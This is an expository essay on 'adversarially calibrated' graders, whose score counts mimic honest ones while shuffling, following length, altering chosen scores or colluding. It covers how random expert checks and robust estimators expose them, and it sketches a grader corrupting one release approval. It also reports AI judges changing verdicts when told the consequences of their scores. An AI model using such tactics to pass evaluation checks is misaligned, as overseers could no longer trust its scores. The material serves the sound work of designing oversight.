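An *adversarially calibrated grader* produces scores whose statistics look like those of an honest grader. This doesn't have to be deliberate. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned models on human scores, the models' scores became about as spread out as the human scores but didn't get much closer to them. The statistical problem is to determine which tests such a grader can pass, and how much harm it can still do if it passes them all.

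### The shuffling argument

Suppose an honest grader passes 700 of 1,000 answers. A second grader also gives 700 passes and 300 fails, but assigns them to the answers at random. Both graders have the same score counts, so a test that uses only a grader's score counts must return the same verdict for both.

A grader that tosses a weighted coin matches the honest pass rate only on average, so it might pass 690 or 712 answers instead of 700. Shuffling the honest scores preserves their distribution exactly, on any scale, so every statistic computed from the counts also matches, including the mean and the entropy. The proof also covers non-random shuffles. A grader can give exactly 700 passes while passing all 250 bad answers and failing 300 good ones, which makes 55% of its scores wrong.

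*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) describes a used-car dealer with a motive to imitate an honest distribution. In the example, 30% of the dealer's cars are good. The dealer promises to pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% pass and half of those are good, which is just enough to persuade a buyer. But the buyer sees only how many cars pass, so the dealer can instead fail every good car and pass enough bad ones to keep the pass rate at 60%. The dealer's average payoff per car then rises from 1.2 to 1.5, because any sale earns the same and an unsold good car keeps some value. Every car that passes is now bad, so buyers who expect this won't buy at all.

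The proof also applies to tests that count scores within groups. If a test counts the scores for each source separately, a grader can still pass it by shuffling scores within each source.

### Five imitators

The table compares five dishonest or careless graders with the honest one on the same 1,000 answers. The third grader passes the 700 longest answers, 600 of which are good, so length is a fair clue to quality here. The figures are averages.

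| Grader | Answers passed | Graded correctly | Kappa with an honest grader | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 700 | 900 | 0.57 | |
| Gives a constant score | 1,000 | 750 | 0 | Its own score counts |
| Shuffles its scores | 700 | 600 | 0 | Agreement with honest graders |
| Follows length | 700 | 750 | 0.29 | Comparing answers of similar length |
| Alters 20 chosen scores | 700 | 880 | 0.53 | Re-grading a random sample |
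| Belongs to a colluding majority | 700 | 600 | 0 | A few trusted scores |

The constant grader, which passes everything, hardly imitates an honest distribution, since other graders pass about 70% of randomly assigned answers from the same pool. It would go undetected only if nearly all the answers deserved the same score.

The shuffler gives each score exactly as often as an honest grader would. If it also repeats its earlier score whenever it sees the same answer again, scoring answers twice won't detect it. Comparing its scores with those of honest graders will, because it is as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one. To match the joint distribution of its scores and theirs, it would have to predict which answers they pass, which requires some information about the answers.

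### An experiment with simulated imitators

*Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested how well agreement exposes such raters. The data contained 47,688 responses from 2,039 people, who rated how happy or unhappy images made them feel. Most of the 11,038 images had only four to eight raters. The images had no correct ratings, since people can honestly feel differently about the same picture.

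The researchers' model uses only whether each pair of raters agreed, meaning that their ratings were close together in the overall distribution. Each rater has a reliability τ, the chance of responding seriously to an image. If a response is serious, another rater agrees with it at a rate that depends on how typical that second rater's reactions are. If it is careless, others agree with it at a fixed chance rate γ. A rater whom others match only at the chance rate therefore gets a low τ, though a serious person with unusual feelings can in principle keep a high one.

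The researchers then added ten simulated raters that each labelled 50 images at random, using the scores in the same proportions as the whole population. They repeated this ten times. More than half of the simulated raters received a τ of 0.2 or less, and none reached 0.6.

This is a good result for raters whose score counts contained no clue, but no cutoff cleanly separates the imitators from real raters. The remaining imitators fell between 0.2 and 0.6, as did many real raters. Removing everyone below 0.5 would discard about half of all the labels. A cutoff of 0.6 would have caught every imitator, but would discard at least as many labels. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the imitators worked independently and made up only 0.5% of the raters. Ye and colleagues add that γ has to be chosen by hand, and that their model may mistake a minority of serious raters who react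 differently for spammers.

### Scores that follow a cheap feature

The grader that goes by length has a kappa of 0.29 with an honest grader, about half the kappa between two honest graders. An honest grader with poor judgement could have the same kappa, so the shortcut can't be identified from this figure alone. Computing kappa separately for long and short answers can distinguish the two graders. The one that goes by length passes every long answer and fails every short one, so its kappa with an honest grader is 0 within each group. A weak but honest grader's kappa would usually stay above 0.

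If the other graders also go by length, they will agree with the length grader almost perfectly, and a simple peer-prediction scheme can reward them all more than honest graders. The developer then needs trusted scores, but these can also follow surface features such as length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that developers often label answers by how they were produced, for example by labelling everything from one model as the better answer. If surface features alone predict those labels, even perfect agreement with them is uninformative. The length grader would get full marks on a gold set of long good answers and short bad ones, so the set also needs long bad answers and short good ones.

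### A few altered scores

The fifth grader in the table grades 980 answers honestly. It passes ten bad answers that it favours and fails ten good ones to keep its total passes at 700. On average, it agrees with an honest grader on 804 answers, while two honest graders agree on 820. Chance moves that number by about 12, so a single comparison would usually miss the change. Comparing pass rates between sources might reveal the favoured answers if all ten came from one small source, but it can't if they are scattered across sources.

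Random checks don't require the developer to guess where the altered scores are. Suppose a share *f* of the scores is corrupted and a trusted expert correctly re-grades *n* answers chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one corrupted score is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With *f* = 0.02 and *n* = 149, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.95. When *f* is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/*f* checks.

| Share of scores corrupted | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
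|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very large batch. If exactly 20 of 1,000 scores are corrupted, 138 checks are enough, because the expert never draws the same answer twice. It doesn't matter which scores the grader corrupts, as long as it can't predict which answers the expert will check.

An expert who finds a corrupted score may not be able to tell it from an honest mistake. The honest grader gets 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong and the targeting grader gets 120 wrong, so one wrong score is weak evidence of targeting. Distinguishing a 12% error rate from a known normal rate of 10%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, would take about 1,850 checks, which is more than the batch contains. The figure of 149 checks is useful when honest graders almost never make mistakes, or when the expert can see that a mistake has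 no innocent explanation.

The checks also have to be random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that researchers commonly compare AI judges with experts on a convenience sample and typically don't justify its size. If the sample contains mostly short, easy answers, the checks will probably miss corrupted scores on long ones.

### Correcting the average

Even when random checks can't show which scores are corrupted, they can correct the estimated share of good answers. Let *m*ᵢ be a prediction of answer *i*'s true score, based on the grader's verdict, and let *Y*ᵢ be the expert's score. *R*ᵢ is 1 if the expert checks the answer and 0 if not, and φᵢ is the chance of a check. The estimate is

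$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

Suppose the developer uses the shuffler's verdicts as the predictions and checks each answer with probability 0.1. The expert finds 22 good answers that the shuffler failed and 18 bad ones that it passed. Each checked answer stands for ten, so the estimate is 0.70 + 10 × (22 − 18)/1,000 = 0.74, close to the true 0.75.

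*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random checks as the default because their validity depends only on a design that the evaluator controls. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't assume that the AI judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent. Both methods can check some kinds of answers more often than others, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked.

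A bad grader makes the estimate less precise. With 100 checks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points using the honest grader's verdicts and 6 using the shuffler's. Ignoring the shuffler and averaging the expert's scores would give about 4. Both papers therefore use the checked answers to estimate how much weight to give the graders' verdicts.

Developers who repeatedly check the results and stop when they seem decisive need wider intervals. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 runs in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every answer. In 46.5% of the runs, the interval excluded the true value at some point. With a method designed for repeated checks, this happened in 0.5%.

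### A colluding majority

Graders who collude can also imitate the joint distribution. Suppose they shuffle the true answer key, agree to grade by the shuffled version, and each make random errors like an honest grader's. Every colluder passes about 700 answers, and any two of them have a kappa of 0.57, just like two honest graders. Kappa between a colluder and an honest grader is about 0. The table of scores therefore contains two groups with the same internal statistics, and nothing in it shows which is honest.

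If the colluders outnumber the other graders, a majority vote produces the colluders' answer, and so would the Dawid–Skene method. The tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) notes that majority voting implicitly assumes raters are equally reliable and independent.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, work out how many honest graders are needed when there are no trusted scores. If graders *j* and *k* have error rates *e*ⱼ and *e*ₖ, they agree with probability

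$$1 - e_j - e_k + 2e_je_k + 2c_{jk}$$

where *c*ⱼₖ measures how far the two tend to err on the same items. For two honest graders it is 0, and the formula gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.82. The agreement rates alone don't determine the error rates, because each pair of graders adds its own unknown *c*.

Kleindessner and Awasthi therefore assume that at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* graders have constant error rates below one half and make their errors independently. With 20 graders, 12 must meet these conditions, and the other eight may collude in any way. At most one solution then fits the agreement rates, and the method recovers every grader's error rate as the number of items grows. When exactly half the graders are honest, there can be two solutions. The researchers construct such a case, in which a different half is honest in each solution.

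Without trusted scores, *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) can in principle handle far more adversaries than honest raters, but only under extra assumptions, including that the adversaries look at the items but not at the honest raters' responses.

AI judges that share mistakes, as Kohli's nine did, can behave like a colluding majority without coordinating. Random human checks are much less vulnerable to this problem. When Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges whose errors became more dependent, the average error of a method without human labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With random human checks of 10% of the items, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

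### Recovery when most graders are malicious

A few trusted scores can separate the honest group from the colluders. Suppose each group is large enough for its majority vote to reproduce its own key. When 75% of answers are good, a shuffled key agrees with the true one on 62.5% of all answers (0.75² + 0.25²). If an expert scores ten random answers, the shuffled key will match all ten scores less than 1% of the time, however many colluders use it.

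Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, turn this idea into a theorem. In its simplest form, *n* raters evaluate *n* items with true quality between 0 and 1, and a manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, which means that their ratings match the manager's on average. This fraction can be well below one half.
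- The reliable raters make independent errors. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.
- Each rater receives randomly chosen items, and the manager rates some items only after everyone else has finished.

Suppose each rater rates *k* items and the manager rates *k*₀, where

$$k \ge \frac{C}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \ge \frac{C'\,\log\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

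and *C* and *C*′ are unspecified constants. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the manager can find a set of βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set. Neither *k* nor *k*₀ grows with the number of items or raters.

The method works because reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best. They form a group containing at least a fraction α of all raters, and at most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist. The manager can compare each group with a few trusted ratings and keep the best match. In practice, two raters seldom rate the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern that many rows of the table share. It also allows each rater the same number of top items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave half of the items the highest rating would have more influence than an honest rater who rated only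 a tenth of them highly.

In a more general version, reliable raters can be harsher than the manager, as long as they prefer any item the manager considers clearly better. A rater who matches the manager's pass/fail verdict only 60% of the time can still qualify as reliable.

The formulas are more useful for showing how the number of ratings grows than for planning a project. With α = β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 160,000 ratings per rater, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Halving α multiplies that by eight. The second gives about 740 ratings for the manager, again before the constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' requirement is probably higher than necessary, but that the manager's is close to the minimum when α ≤ β.

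*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) extends the approach to other problems in which most of the data may be false. An algorithm produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is roughly right, and a little trusted data is used to choose between them. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, so the final answers were inaccurate too. The 2025 paper calls the best achievable accuracy an interesting open question.

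### How further tests limit the bias

Each additional test limits how a grader can shuffle scores without being detected. A grader checked only on its total counts can give any score to any answer, as long as the totals look honest. If its counts for each source are also checked, it can no longer favour one source over another. If it also has to agree with honest graders, altering about 30 of the 1,000 scores would lower its expected agreement by two standard deviations, so a grader that passes all these tests has to score nearly every answer honestly.

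Random checks can show how large the remaining bias could be. If an expert who can recognise corrupted scores re-grades 300 random answers and finds none, the corrupted share *f* is below 1% with 95% confidence. Corruption can change the pass rate of a source that supplies a share *w* of the answers by at most *f*/*w*. With *f* at 1%, that limit is 2 percentage points for a source with half of the answers and 10 points for one with a tenth, while a source with 1% of the answers could still have every score corrupted.

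Forecasting research has a similar result. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being good are good. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert who must pass a calibration test can average truthful forecasts together but can't make them more extreme. If the truthful forecasts are 90% for half of the answers and 50% for the rest, the expert can say 70% for all of them, but can't say 100% and 40%. Testing each half separately would expose the averaging. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) proves a general link between passing a family of tests and being calibrated within many subgroups.

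Passing such tests doesn't prove skill, though. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that a strategic forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass a calibration test whatever happens.

Fixed counts can also change a grader's incentives. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) studies people who report their preferences on many independent decisions and must report each preference as often as it normally occurs. Anyone who exaggerates how much one decision matters has to understate another. If the decision rule is efficient, reporting as truthfully as these quotas allow is an equilibrium, and the share of lies shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. A later correction, *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022), loosens one bound but confirms the theorem.

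Whether a quota stops a grader from cheating depends on the grader's motive. Lin and Liu replace the car dealer with a school that wants all its students to find jobs but gains more from placing a strong one. If the school passed weak students in place of strong ones, its average payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, so it has no reason to cheat. Under a quota, a grader that only wants as many passes as possible also has nothing to gain from cheating. A quota doesn't stop a grader that wants to help a particular source. It also doesn't stop a lazy one that shuffles scores to avoid reading, since neither model accounts for the effort of grading.

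The reply to pessimism also depends on how much the tests cover. Ameur and colleagues divided AI agents' work into 48 categories by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five human-labelled successes and five failures in each. Categories that met this standard covered only 21% of the work with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. If a fifth of the work is in untested categories, then without assumptions about those categories, the true success rate could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. In one of their examples, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and the true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from the tested work gave 43.1%, outside the range.

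### When one score decides

A small remaining bias is tolerable when the developer averages many scores. One corrupted score in 1,000 changes the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The bias matters far more when the developer uses the scores to pick a single winner, because one inflated score can put a bad answer at the top.

The extreme case is a single approval that decides whether a company releases an AI system. A grader could score 999 routine items honestly and corrupt only this one. If the approval were sampled like any other of the 1,000 items, 149 random checks would have only a 15% chance of including it, and it would take 950 checks to raise that chance to 95%. Honest scores on routine items are also weak evidence that the grader judged the approval honestly, since Gupta and colleagues found that AI judges can change their verdicts on the same answers when their instructions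 mention the consequences of the scores.

The developer can have a trusted expert re-grade the approval itself, which takes only one check. But the expert must be able to tell whether the approval is right, and a release decision may depend on the kind of safety judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider systematically flawed in people.
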